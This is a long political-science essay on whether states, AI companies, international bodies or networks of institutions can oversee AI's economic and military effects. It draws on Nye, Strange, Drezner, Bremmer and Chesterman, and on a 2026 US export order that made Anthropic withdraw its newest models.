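# Who Can Oversee AI's Economic and Military Consequences When Power Is Dispersed

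## What it means to oversee AI, and what it means for power to be dispersed

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to learn what an actor is doing with AI, set rules for that use, enforce them, and repair or absorb the harm when the rules fail. The harm can be economic, such as lost jobs or a market crash, or military, such as an attack by a weapon that picks its own targets. Governments oversee most dangerous technologies, but they share the oversight of AI, willingly or not, with the companies that build AI systems, the many people and groups who use or copy those systems, and international organisations.

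*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why a single government cannot oversee AI within its own borders. The firms that develop AI operate in several jurisdictions, and AI's effects also cross borders. For example, a country with loose rules on military AI may gain an edge over stricter countries, which then have a reason to loosen their own rules.

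### The four tasks of oversight

Overseers first have to find out what AI is doing. A finance ministry that wants to know whether AI is reducing its payroll tax revenue has to learn which employers have replaced staff with software, and employers have little reason to announce it. The facts are even harder to get on a battlefield. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US defence official, wrote about the war in Ukraine in *Artificial intelligence and national security*, a 2024 syndicated column in the Oman Observer. Russian jamming had cut the link between Ukrainian operators and their drones, so the Ukrainians programmed the drones to make the final decision about when to fire. Such a drone looks much like a remotely piloted one, so an inspector would need the code or the logs to tell them apart.

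Setting rules is the oversight task that has seen the most activity. Tallberg and colleagues used a Council of Europe inventory to count 154 AI initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021, and 166 by international organisations. The count gives little indication of legal force, since it includes both non-binding principles and the European Union's AI Act, a law that covers many sectors of the economy. Military rules have come more slowly. Diplomats at the United Nations spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. When Nye wrote his Oman Observer column in 2024, countries had still not agreed on a ban.

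A rule then has to be enforced. A tax on AI profits raises only what the state can collect, and companies can book those profits abroad. Strange (1999), in *The Westfailure system*, argued that tax havens constrain national regulators. Export controls are the military counterpart. Nye's Oman Observer column describes American limits on China's access to the most advanced chips and to the costly Dutch machines that make them. The United States could write that rule alone, but it needed the Dutch government to enforce the limits on the machines.

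The last task is dealing with the results. The Australian government had to rescind 400,000 debts after Robodebt, a scheme for detecting mistaken social security payments, went wrong. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly ordered families to repay child benefits, pushing tens of thousands of them into poverty, and the government resigned. Tallberg and colleagues cite both cases. For a military example, Nye once asked an audience to imagine a computer worm like Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, cutting off power across southern Britain. The government would have to restore power whoever was responsible, but it could not retaliate until it knew whether the attacker was another state, a criminal gang or a few hackers.

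Different actors can carry out different oversight tasks. A company may know exactly how its customers use a model but have no sanction beyond closing their accounts, while a parliament that can fine those customers may have no idea what they are doing.

### Power transition and power diffusion

Nye's blackout example comes from *The Future of Power* (Nye, 2011), a lecture at the London institute Chatham House in which he distinguished two shifts in world politics. Power transition is the movement of power from one state to another. His example of this was Asia, which in 1800 had more than half of the world's people and more than half of its output. By 1900 it still had more than half of the people but only a fifth of the output, and it is now recovering its old share. Power diffusion is the movement of power from states, Eastern or Western, to non-state actors, which are organisations and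 people outside government that act across borders, from Oxfam and Shell to al-Qaeda.

In Nye's account, power spreads because technology gets cheaper. Computing became a thousand times cheaper in the last quarter of the twentieth century. When Nye worked on nuclear non-proliferation in the Carter administration, the ability to photograph any place on earth at one-metre resolution was a secret that cost billions of dollars. By 2011 anyone could get a better picture free from Google Earth. Terrorists gained power too. Al-Qaeda killed more Americans in 2001 than the Japanese government did in December 1941. Nye called this the privatisation of war.

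Three months before the lecture, Nye (2011) wrote in a newspaper column, *The Reality of Virtual Power*, that more was happening outside governments' control, "outside the control of even the most powerful of them". A state can still control as much as it ever did, because more is happening overall. Nye thought that states still mattered but now acted alongside many others.

Nye pictured world politics as a chessboard with three levels. The top board was military power, where the United States stood alone in 2011. The middle board was economic relations between states, where several powers balanced one another. The bottom board was whatever crosses borders outside government control, such as financial flows, pandemics and cyberattacks, and nobody was in charge there. Military superiority is of little use on the bottom board, and governments get results only by working with others. Nye had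 already granted that Shell's annual sales were fifteen times Jamaica's gross domestic product. But when an audience member pressed him on corporations, he would not rank them above states overall, because they have no armies and little of the legitimacy that a well-run government enjoys.

### Strange, Mathews and Naím

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, had made a more sweeping claim fifteen years earlier. In *The declining authority of states*, the opening chapter of her book *The Retreat of the State*, Strange (1996) suggested that heads of government may be the last to notice how much authority over their own economies they have lost to markets and an odd assortment of private bodies. The Susan Strange Archive's *The Retreat of the State*, a summary of the book, places these bodies on a spectrum from the Mafia, which undermines the state, to the big accountancy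 firms, which support the state by working with it. The loss is easy to miss because governments have intervened more in their citizens' lives. Strange made a partial exception for the United States. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, reports that Strange blamed the loss on privatisation, the offshoring of manufacturing and corporate tax avoidance, combined with new technology. On this account, states gave up some of their authority voluntarily, since governments chose to privatise.

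In *Power Shift* (Foreign Affairs, 1997), Jessica Mathews argued that states were sharing power with businesses, international organisations and citizens' groups. Her main cause is close to Nye's. Computers and telecommunications had broken governments' monopoly on large amounts of information, and they favoured networks over hierarchies such as governments. Private currency traders were moving $1.3 trillion a day, more than the foreign exchange reserves of all governments combined. At the climate talks before the 1992 Earth Summit, the island state of Vanuatu handed its delegation to a London-based group of international lawyers and gained serious influence. But Mathews warned that only states can tax and impose order, and that if they can do less, less will get done. Her forecast that the threat of war between states would keep declining now looks wrong, which matters here because she thought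 security was the one field where states had kept most of their power.

Moisés Naím, a former editor of *Foreign Policy*, disagreed with both Nye and Mathews about the cause, telling an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) that information technology did not explain the change. In *The End of Power*, Naím (2013) points to three changes in how people live. There are more people, with more money and better health, and they are harder to control. They and their savings move more easily, so rulers and firms lose their captive audiences. They also expect more. Some power passes to "micropowers" such as insurgents, start-ups and fringe parties, but in Naím's view a good deal of it decays. In an interview that year, *Why Power Is Decaying in the Modern World* (2013), he described power as "easier to acquire, harder to use, and easier to lose", and warned of a deadlock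 in which everyone can block an agenda and nobody can push one through.

That thesis has needed the most revision. In *Power Failure?*, a reviewer for the *Journal of Democracy* doubted that authoritarian rulers were in retreat and expected the shrewder ones to adapt. Naím later came to much the same view. In *The Peril*, the introduction to his 2022 book *The Revenge of Power*, he argued that the forces dispersing power had provoked others that concentrate it, and that the outcome was undecided.

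If Nye is right that power spreads where prices fall, then how far AI spreads power depends on which parts of it are cheap. Using a model is cheap, and so is copying one that its developer has published, but building one of the best models is very expensive.

### The AI supply chain

The expensive inputs to AI start with compute, the specialised chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Nye's Oman Observer column lists compute as one of three key resources for AI, along with data and skilled engineers. Of the three, only compute includes physical goods that customs officers can hold.

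A few companies design the chips, led by the American firm Nvidia. Most designers own no factories and send their plans to manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off. The actors at these stages are a handful of firms and the governments that license their exports.

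Finished chips go into data centres. Some developers own their data centres, and many rent capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing they buy, but not necessarily what they do with it.

The model developer uses this capacity for training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers decide what a model will refuse to do, what tests it undergoes and who may use it, so governments that want a say at this stage have to work through the developers.

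The next party is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, such as a bank screening loans, a hospital, a tax office or an army. The deployer often sends requests over the internet to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so one of them can watch for misuse and cut off access. Banking and medical regulators and military commanders also have their usual authority over deployers in their own fields.

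Both kinds of control weaken at the final stage. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users need no account, and the developer cannot see how they use the model or take it back. Users may include universities and criminal gangs, and they can remove the model's built-in refusals. A frontier company's customer can also move up the chain and become its competitor through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

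Real companies do not keep to one stage. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains frontier models and deploys them in its own products.

### Losing power and not using it

A government may fail to control something because it has lost the power to do so, or because it does not use the power it has. Strange's 1999 article describes both cases. In finance, supervisors lacked the power because money crossed borders almost instantly, while they could trace it only slowly and with painstaking effort. On the environment, governments had the technical knowledge and suitable policies but lacked the political will to apply them. Nye made a similar point about the American budget deficit in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Power* (2011). A commission had shown that solutions existed, but that did not mean the country would have the will to adopt them.

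A state that wants to recall an AI model's weights from thousands of private computers has lost the power to do so. A state that could order a developer to test a model before release, but declines for fear that a rival country will pull ahead, still has that power, though it may lack the nerve to use it. Reis argues that this kind of reluctance is deep-seated, because governments draw national strength from powerful companies and so have reason to rely on them instead of constraining them. Naím's deadlock is a third case, in which the legal tools exist and many officials want to use them, but enough others can block their use.

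The distinction between being powerless and being unwilling blurs when using a power would do serious harm to the government that uses it. Mathews notes in Foreign Affairs that states can defy the markets if they accept losing foreign capital, technology and jobs. The US government could rescue the Mexican peso in 1994 only on terms that suited the bond markets. Whether to call such a government powerless or unwilling is partly a matter of words. A serious attempt that failed is much stronger evidence of lost power than the absence of any attempt, since officials who never tried may have been indifferent or may have expected to fail.

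Five views compete over who can oversee AI under these conditions:

- States can, because they alone tax, command armies and compel the companies on their territory.
- Companies already do, because they run the systems and decide who gets access, a situation that the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls a technopolar order.
- Only a new international body could, because no state can inspect or bind the others by itself.
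- A network of overlapping institutions is enough, even with no central authority above them, an arrangement that Tallberg and colleagues call a regime complex.
- Nobody can, because capable models will spread whatever anyone decides, and societies should put their effort into living with them.

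## The view that states still hold the decisive powers

A decade after Strange and Mathews described power shifting away from governments, Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued that governments had kept most of it. He made the case in a 2007 book, *All Politics Is Global*, and summarised it in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), an online debate journal. Drezner wrote that globalisation matters, but that the governments of large markets still write the rules of the world economy. At the time, those markets were the United States and the European Union (EU).

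### When great powers agree

Drezner (2007) argues in *Bringing the Great Powers Back In*, the opening chapter of his book, that market size determines which governments matter, because a company that wants to sell to Americans or Europeans has to meet their standards. Whether those governments agree depends on how hard it would be for each to change its existing rules. Change is hardest in industries such as farming, where people cannot easily move or switch trades and so fight it politically. Drezner expects effective global rules when the great powers agree and "fragmented or ineffective" governance when they do not.

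Two of his cases show the contrast. After the financial crises of the 1990s, American and European officials both wanted stricter financial codes and got them through small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum, although their own banks were unenthusiastic. The United States and Europe disagreed about genetically modified food, neither could change the other's position, and the rest of the world split between their two sets of rules.

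Drug patents are a harder case for Drezner. Campaigners such as Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières appeared to win in 2001, when the members of the World Trade Organization agreed to relax patent rules for public health. The United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms, and Drezner concluded that activists' victories do not last. According to Cato Unbound's summary of her reply, Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance, credited small states and campaigners with determining which policy took effect in the same dispute. In the reply itself, Florini said that Drezner would be more convincing without his "sweeping statements" that such actors do not matter.

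When pressed on the rise of Asia, Drezner granted in Cato Unbound's *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (2007) that more great powers would make agreement harder. AI governance faces that problem. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, describes how the Chinese government subordinates private firms to its own aims and how the US federal government is moving in the same direction to win a race with China. The EU relies mainly on regulation. If Drezner is right, AI governance should look more like that of genetically modified food than that of finance, with strong states, rival rulebooks and no common oversight.

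### Hubs, surveillance and cut-offs

A state can also exert power abroad without any agreement, through what Farrell and Newman (2019) call weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

The argument starts with how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few members become hubs. SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Hubs tend to last because a bank that left SWIFT by itself would lose its link to the others.

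Every hub is in some state's territory. Most are in rich industrial countries, especially the United States, because those countries led innovation when the networks formed. This is true even of the internet, although its early enthusiasts thought it had no centre for a government to seize. About 300 cables carry 97 per cent of its traffic between continents.

A government with authority over a hub can order it to hand over information about the traffic. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also order the hub to cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To give either order, a government needs domestic laws and agencies as well as territory. In 2019 they judged that the United States and its allies could together give SWIFT both kinds of order. They also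 judged that the United States could monitor the internet without its allies' consent, but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from it.

Much of the AI supply chain fits this pattern, including frontier models that run on their developers' servers. But Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and open-weight models nearly meet that description.

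### What only a state can do to an AI company

Control of hubs is one of several powers that states have over AI companies and that no rival company or campaign group can match:

- They can license exports, which means forbidding a company to sell chips or access to a model abroad without a permit.
- They can grant or refuse the land and power permits that a data centre needs. In the United States these decisions fall mostly to states, counties and utility regulators.
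- They can buy or refuse to buy. A large government is a valuable customer, and its refusal can put off other buyers.
- They can sue. Private parties can do that too, but a government can also bring criminal charges and enforce competition law. In 1997, for example, the European Commission found that SWIFT was a monopoly and made it open its network to more institutions.
- They can tax profits, computing or electricity, within the limits that tax havens set.
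- They can nationalise. The US government took over the country's telephone network in 1918 and ran it for a year.

On 12 June 2026 the US government used its licensing power to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

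Officials worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 export control law, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. The institution that Farrell and Newman had found missing for the internet therefore seems to have existed for AI models, under a law written mainly for other goods.

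The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lists several promises Anthropic had made by then. The company would give federal officials its frontier models to test before release, and it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The order therefore won officials a way to learn about future models, which is the part of oversight where governments are usually weakest.

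### The shadow of hierarchy

States can influence companies without ordering them to act. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for bargaining among parties who know a state could impose a decision on them. Companies in that position often regulate themselves because they expect the state to legislate if they do not.

Control of internet addresses is an early example. In the 1990s Jon Postel, one of the internet's technical pioneers, planned a global body to manage them with help from a United Nations agency. According to Farrell and Newman, the US government threatened him with criminal sanctions unless he backed down. It then gave the job to ICANN, a private non-profit corporation in California, under a contract that left Washington an implicit veto. ICANN's private members led the rule-making, but the government had chosen them for that role.

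OpenAI's conduct in June 2026 looks similar. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few approved customers after a government request. Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. OpenAI may have had other reasons to be careful, but it made its decision while Anthropic, its main rival, was still under a government order.

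Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applies Scharpf's idea to diplomacy. Natorski found that governments kept control at each stage of international talks on AI, although companies, academics and campaigners usually attend the meetings. Governments set the agenda, as Japan, Italy and Canada did when they chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. They also negotiated the texts. More than 2,000 delegates attended a summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had already begun negotiating the outcome with other states. When the Council of Europe drafted its AI convention, the United States got observers excluded from the most sensitive talks. Governments also kept responsibility for carrying out the commitments in their own countries.

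This is good evidence about who controls AI diplomacy, but it is weaker evidence about who controls AI itself, because most of the texts are not binding and a company loses little by letting diplomats write them. Natorski acknowledges that companies may shape what governments want, and leaves open whether companies could build a lasting system of rules of their own.

### Few states have these powers

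The strongest examples for this view are American. Farrell and Newman say that only the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China can weaponize networks, though others may disrupt them. Most governments have no AI champions of their own to discipline and are struggling just to make commercial AI products available in their countries, according to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (2026). For these governments, state control of the AI industry may mean control by another state.

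Defenders of the state-centred view can reply that oversight requires only the few governments with the important companies on their territory to be capable, rather than all 190. That answers the doubt about whether anyone can restrain the companies, but it does little to help a country cut off by an order from Washington.

Middle powers do have some room for manoeuvre. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies three "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and avoid committing themselves fully to Washington or Beijing:

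- South Korea delays. Its firms make most of the world's memory chips, and in 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China, while it depends on the United States for security. It used this position to win exemptions from American chip export controls for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.
- Singapore works with each side on particular subjects. Outsiders cannot fully inspect how an AI model reaches its answers, so Tran argues that they put more weight on audits and certificates from a government they trust. Singapore has offered a framework for governing AI since 2019.
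- India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion from security towards development, and similar language appeared in later AI talks.

South Korea has the strongest position of the three because both great powers need its chips, but the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke the exemptions. India's achievement is mostly in wording, and Tran does not claim that being central to a network leads directly to influence. None of the three could have ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model worldwide.

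They might do better together. CERRE recommends that the EU and the middle powers build a shared alternative to the American and Chinese models. An article in Just Security points to the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members had to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies failed. The comparison is imperfect because countries cannot stockpile access to a model on someone else's servers the way they stockpile oil.

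The great powers are vulnerable too. In Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman argue that a 2025 deal between Washington and Beijing marked when other states began using against the United States the methods it had used on them.

### Authority is divided inside the state

"The state" is also made up of many bodies, and they often disagree. California and New York have passed AI laws close to the Biden administration's approach, while the Trump administration has taken a different one, and CERRE regards the conflict as unresolved. Federal departments can also disagree. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, but the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June.

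Courts can rule that a president lacks a power he thought he had. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Anyone who lists nationalisation among the state's powers over AI needs to specify which branch of government would order it and under what law.

In the 2007 debate with Drezner, Kal Raustiala, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that lobbies and pressure groups multiplied in American domestic politics because the state was growing and had more to give them. The presence of many such groups around a government therefore does not prove that it is weak. Divided authority can even make things harder for a company, since California may legislate when the federal government will not. But divided authority is better suited to stopping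 or punishing a company than to giving it one consistent set of rules.

### Having a power is not using it

CERRE counts a state as controlling AI only if it is both able and willing to do so, which rules out a government that has credibly promised not to act. For a time the United States looked like such a government. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind a Biden-era AI export rule. An executive order in early June 2026 praised the removal of constraints on developers, but the Anthropic order followed within days.

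That sequence supports the state-centred view in one respect. The government had chosen restraint, and it reversed that choice without new legislation. Companies now have more reason to take official requests seriously.

It also shows how blunt the power was, since the government's effort to keep Fable 5 from foreigners caused Americans to lose it too. Just Security's analysis warns that unless officials consider broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use. Other developers can learn little from these about what they must do to avoid receiving one.

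Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that other governments and companies might decide not to build on American AI. Washington can no longer watch or cut off customers who leave for Chinese or open-weight models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* concludes that American leverage over allies will last only while American models are clearly better than the alternatives and allies trust the terms of access.

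## The view that AI companies now govern

The US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but by then Anthropic had built the model, chosen its safeguards and released it. People who think AI companies now govern give more weight to those decisions than to the government's order.

### Bremmer's technopolar order

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, gave this view its name in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs. In a technopolar order, technology companies hold powers once reserved for states. In his summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer wrote that the internet could end the system of territorial states that dates from 1648. As one example, he noted that Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts after the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, without any government telling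 them to.

Bremmer thought the struggle could end in three ways. States might regain control and split the internet into national blocs, with companies serving their home governments. Companies might escape national control and run a global digital order. Or state dominance might end altogether, with a technological elite providing the public goods that governments used to provide.

Two years later he applied the idea to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued that outside China a handful of companies decide what models can do, who can use them and where. They expected these companies to determine AI's path for at least the next few years, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do". They also acknowledged that cheap open models might spread until small players displaced the large firms.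 Governments would lose control in that case too, but companies would not be governing.

Their remedy was to let companies into the rule-making. Companies would attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, while states kept a final veto. They proposed at least three new institutions:

- A scientific body would establish the facts about AI and its risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
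- The United States and China would agree to slow the spread of dangerous systems, and a third party would monitor chips and data centres, much as inspectors monitor weapons.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would bring regulators together to prevent AI emergencies or respond to them, and would deal directly with the large companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

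The last power would be limited, because removing an upload would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Suleyman also had an interest in the proposal, since it might have given his own company a say. The essay names his company and warns governments against regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests.

### What Bremmer changed in 2025

By 2025 Bremmer no longer thought any of his three futures was arriving. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) wrote that he had pictured companies and states as rivals, but the two were fusing. He had expected "techno-utopians" such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel to try to make the state obsolete, but some were trying to take it over instead. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 US elections and then led a government efficiency drive with access to confidential federal data, while still running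 his companies. Firms close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, did better than firms that relied on open world markets, such as Apple. Bremmer now described a technopolar United States facing a statist China, where the state had taken full control of the country's technology companies.

Part of the reason, according to Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, is that companies cannot scale up AI and other frontier technologies without state support. That explanation weakens his original claim, because a company that needs a government's support has little sovereignty.

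The state could also be driving its fusion with technology companies. In Atal, Taggart and colleagues' *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a collection of essays, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that the US government is enlisting these companies in its rivalry with China. Apple tried to stay neutral, and the Trump administration reprimanded it for moving production to India and Vietnam instead of the United States.

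Open disagreements are one way to tell which side is in charge. In 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian navy. Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Anthropic also objected to the Fable 5 order, but it complied at once. The difference may be that the Commerce Department had a licensing law to use with Anthropic, while the Pentagon lacked a similar legal tool with Musk. Erin Lockwood, in the same collection, quotes a Pentagon official on Musk's decision to cut off Ukrainian forces' access to Starlink that autumn: "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract".

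### Chesterman's silicon sovereigns

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, is more concerned with the decisions about AI that never lead to open disagreement, which are most of them. His *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. By 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford University tracked. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades ago. The funding gap has kept growing. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares $3.3 billion of federal non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of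 American private investment in 2024.

These figures show where the expertise is, but not necessarily who decides. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms largely decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States keep their power over markets, inputs such as chips, and the firms themselves. Because these powers differ in kind and their holders want different things, Chesterman suspects that "neither the builders nor anyone else is holding the plans".

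The Fable 5 order fits this division fairly well. It gave the government some say over timing and perhaps over safeguards, but none over what Anthropic built or how fast. Even the government's say over testing depends on the companies' consent. Chesterman describes American pre-release scrutiny as voluntary and its benchmarking process as classified, and the company commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026 are also voluntary.

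Chesterman finds the same gap in international law. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, United Nations member states committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

### Three kinds of power

Companies may also have power that never shows up in a dispute. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, sort power into three kinds:

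- Instrumental power is direct, observable influence that comes from an actor's own resources, as when a firm lobbies politicians. An employer that uses AI to monitor its workers has this kind of power over them.
- Structural power comes from an actor's position. The few firms with enough data, computing power and talent to build the best AI models can charge everyone else high prices.
- Discursive power is the ability to shape what people want and what they consider normal. After the public took to ChatGPT, companies rushed chatbots into search engines before fully testing them for accuracy and bias, and encouraged people to treat this as an ordinary way to look things up.

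States have all three as well. They can build autonomous weapons, watch their populations more closely and tailor propaganda to each reader.

Discursive power, the ability to shape what people take for granted, is much harder to measure than lobbying money. Suppose a parliament never debates a testing law because its members believe that regulation would hand the lead to China. They may have absorbed that belief from the industry or reached it themselves, and the parliamentary record would look the same. A tally of who won each dispute therefore misses discursive power, but it is also easy to claim that such power was at work without proof.

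Srivastava and Bullock do not expect companies to replace states. They point out that the European Union regulates American technology companies while also working with them to build its "sovereign cloud".

### The governor's dilemma

Governments often give companies power by relying on them. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, in *The governor's dilemma*, start from the premise that no government can do everything itself, so all of them work through intermediaries. A competent intermediary is hard to control because the government needs its skills, so it may act against the government's wishes. But tight control stops the intermediary from developing and using those skills, which can make the policy fail.

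Economists usually treat this as an information problem, in which the intermediary knows things the government does not. In the journal article *Competence versus control*, the same four political scientists argue that the deeper problem is power. The difference matters for AI because most proposals for better oversight involve getting more information out of companies.

A health ministry might want to know whether a new frontier model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The ministry employs some biologists but nobody who has trained such a model. The developer has a team of testers and months of access before release. If the ministry asks for the developer's test results, it would get better evidence than its own staff could have produced.

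In return, the ministry has let the developer choose the questions, decide how hard to push the model for a dangerous answer, and set the score that counts as safe. Suppose the developer hands over its full records, and the ministry's biologists can see that the testers gave up too early. Even with this information, the ministry has no other tests to use if it rejects these. If it complains too loudly, the developer may share less next time or release the model later in that country, and hospitals that want the model will blame the ministry.

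The ministry could take control by writing a fixed set of tests into law. The developer would then run those tests and have little reason to look for dangers they left out. As models improved, the tests would go out of date, and the ministry would receive thorough reports on older risks that missed the new ones.

It would help the ministry to hire its own testers or pay an outside laboratory, since either would make the developer easier to replace. The testers or laboratory would still need access to the model, which a government with a large market can insist on but a small country can only request.

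### Whether companies should govern

The arguments so far concern whether companies govern. Someone could accept them all and still think it a disaster that companies govern, as Chesterman nearly does. Bremmer and Suleyman argue only that companies should help make the rules, because nobody else understands the systems, and because rules written without the companies will fail.

A better argument for company power is that companies can restrain governments. Meta's platforms gave young Russians access to independent news and political dissent until the government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Google employees protested against their company's work on a US military AI project. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Pentagon not to use its model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. If a government turns AI against its own citizens, the company that runs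 the model may be the only organisation able to stop that use quickly.

In Atal and colleagues' collection, Alina Utrata cites the political theorist David Ciepley, who argues that medieval towns and guilds often held democratic values under absolute monarchs, so corporate influence over the state could make the state freer. Today the positions are largely reversed, with democracies chartering business corporations in which only shareholders vote. At many technology companies, the founders hold controlling stakes that are hard to dilute. Utrata concludes that the main problem is the lack of democracy inside these companies.

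The examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Any contractor has the right to refuse to supply a government, and refusing requires no authority over anyone else. The refusal starts to work like a law only when the government has no other supplier. Nor does the power to refuse guarantee that a company will use it with good judgement. Musk said that he kept Starlink out of Crimea to avoid escalating the war. Anyone who approves of Amodei's refusal but condemns Musk's needs a reason beyond preferring one result.

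### Territory, force and legitimacy

Sceptics reply that companies lack the defining features of a state. Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered Bremmer in a 2021 column. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) summarises his point that the number of states has grown steadily since 1945 because national and ethnic groups want the security and autonomy that only self-government provides, which few people want from a software company.

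Some technology investors have tried to acquire territory, without much success. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting companies that bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion set their own taxes and run their own courts. He dropped the plan after an outcry. The founder of Praxis, a company that wants to govern its own territory, went to Greenland to try to buy it and reported that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought".

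Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which controlled half of world trade and had its own troops in the early nineteenth century. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain ended the company's rule and transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. In the 2026 version of *Silicon Sovereigns*, he suggests that governments could conceivably do the same to AI companies if they came to depend on them too heavily, though he sees no appetite for it now.

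Drezner gives the fullest rebuttal in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*. He stresses how much capital depends on the state. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter in 2022, which prompted questions about an American national security review. Washington restricted chip sales to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Drezner also cites Meta's falling share price and Facebook's trouble attracting young people, but that evidence looks weak now, since Meta had 3.35 billion daily users by 2025.

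Companies lack territory and troops, which counts against the claim that they govern as states do, because they cannot resist a government that sends the police. But Musk needed neither territory nor troops to affect the fighting in Ukraine, because he controlled a service that the army depended on. Segal warns that AI firms could similarly cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax. Companies' lack of legitimacy, which Bremmer and Suleyman largely concede, is a reason why they should not govern, but it does not show that they do not govern.

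### When both sides gain

Both Bremmer's first version and its critics tend to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, challenge that assumption. They ask whether each side's actions strengthen or weaken the other, which gives four possibilities, and they examine a case of each:

| Who acts | Effect on the other side | Case |
|---|---|---|
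| Company | Weakens the state | Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election |
| State | Weakens companies | The European Union can fine large platforms up to 6 per cent of annual turnover |
| Company | Strengthens the state | The Chinese developer DeepSeek censors its models and supplies surveillance systems |
| State | Strengthens companies | President Trump cut AI regulation and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres |

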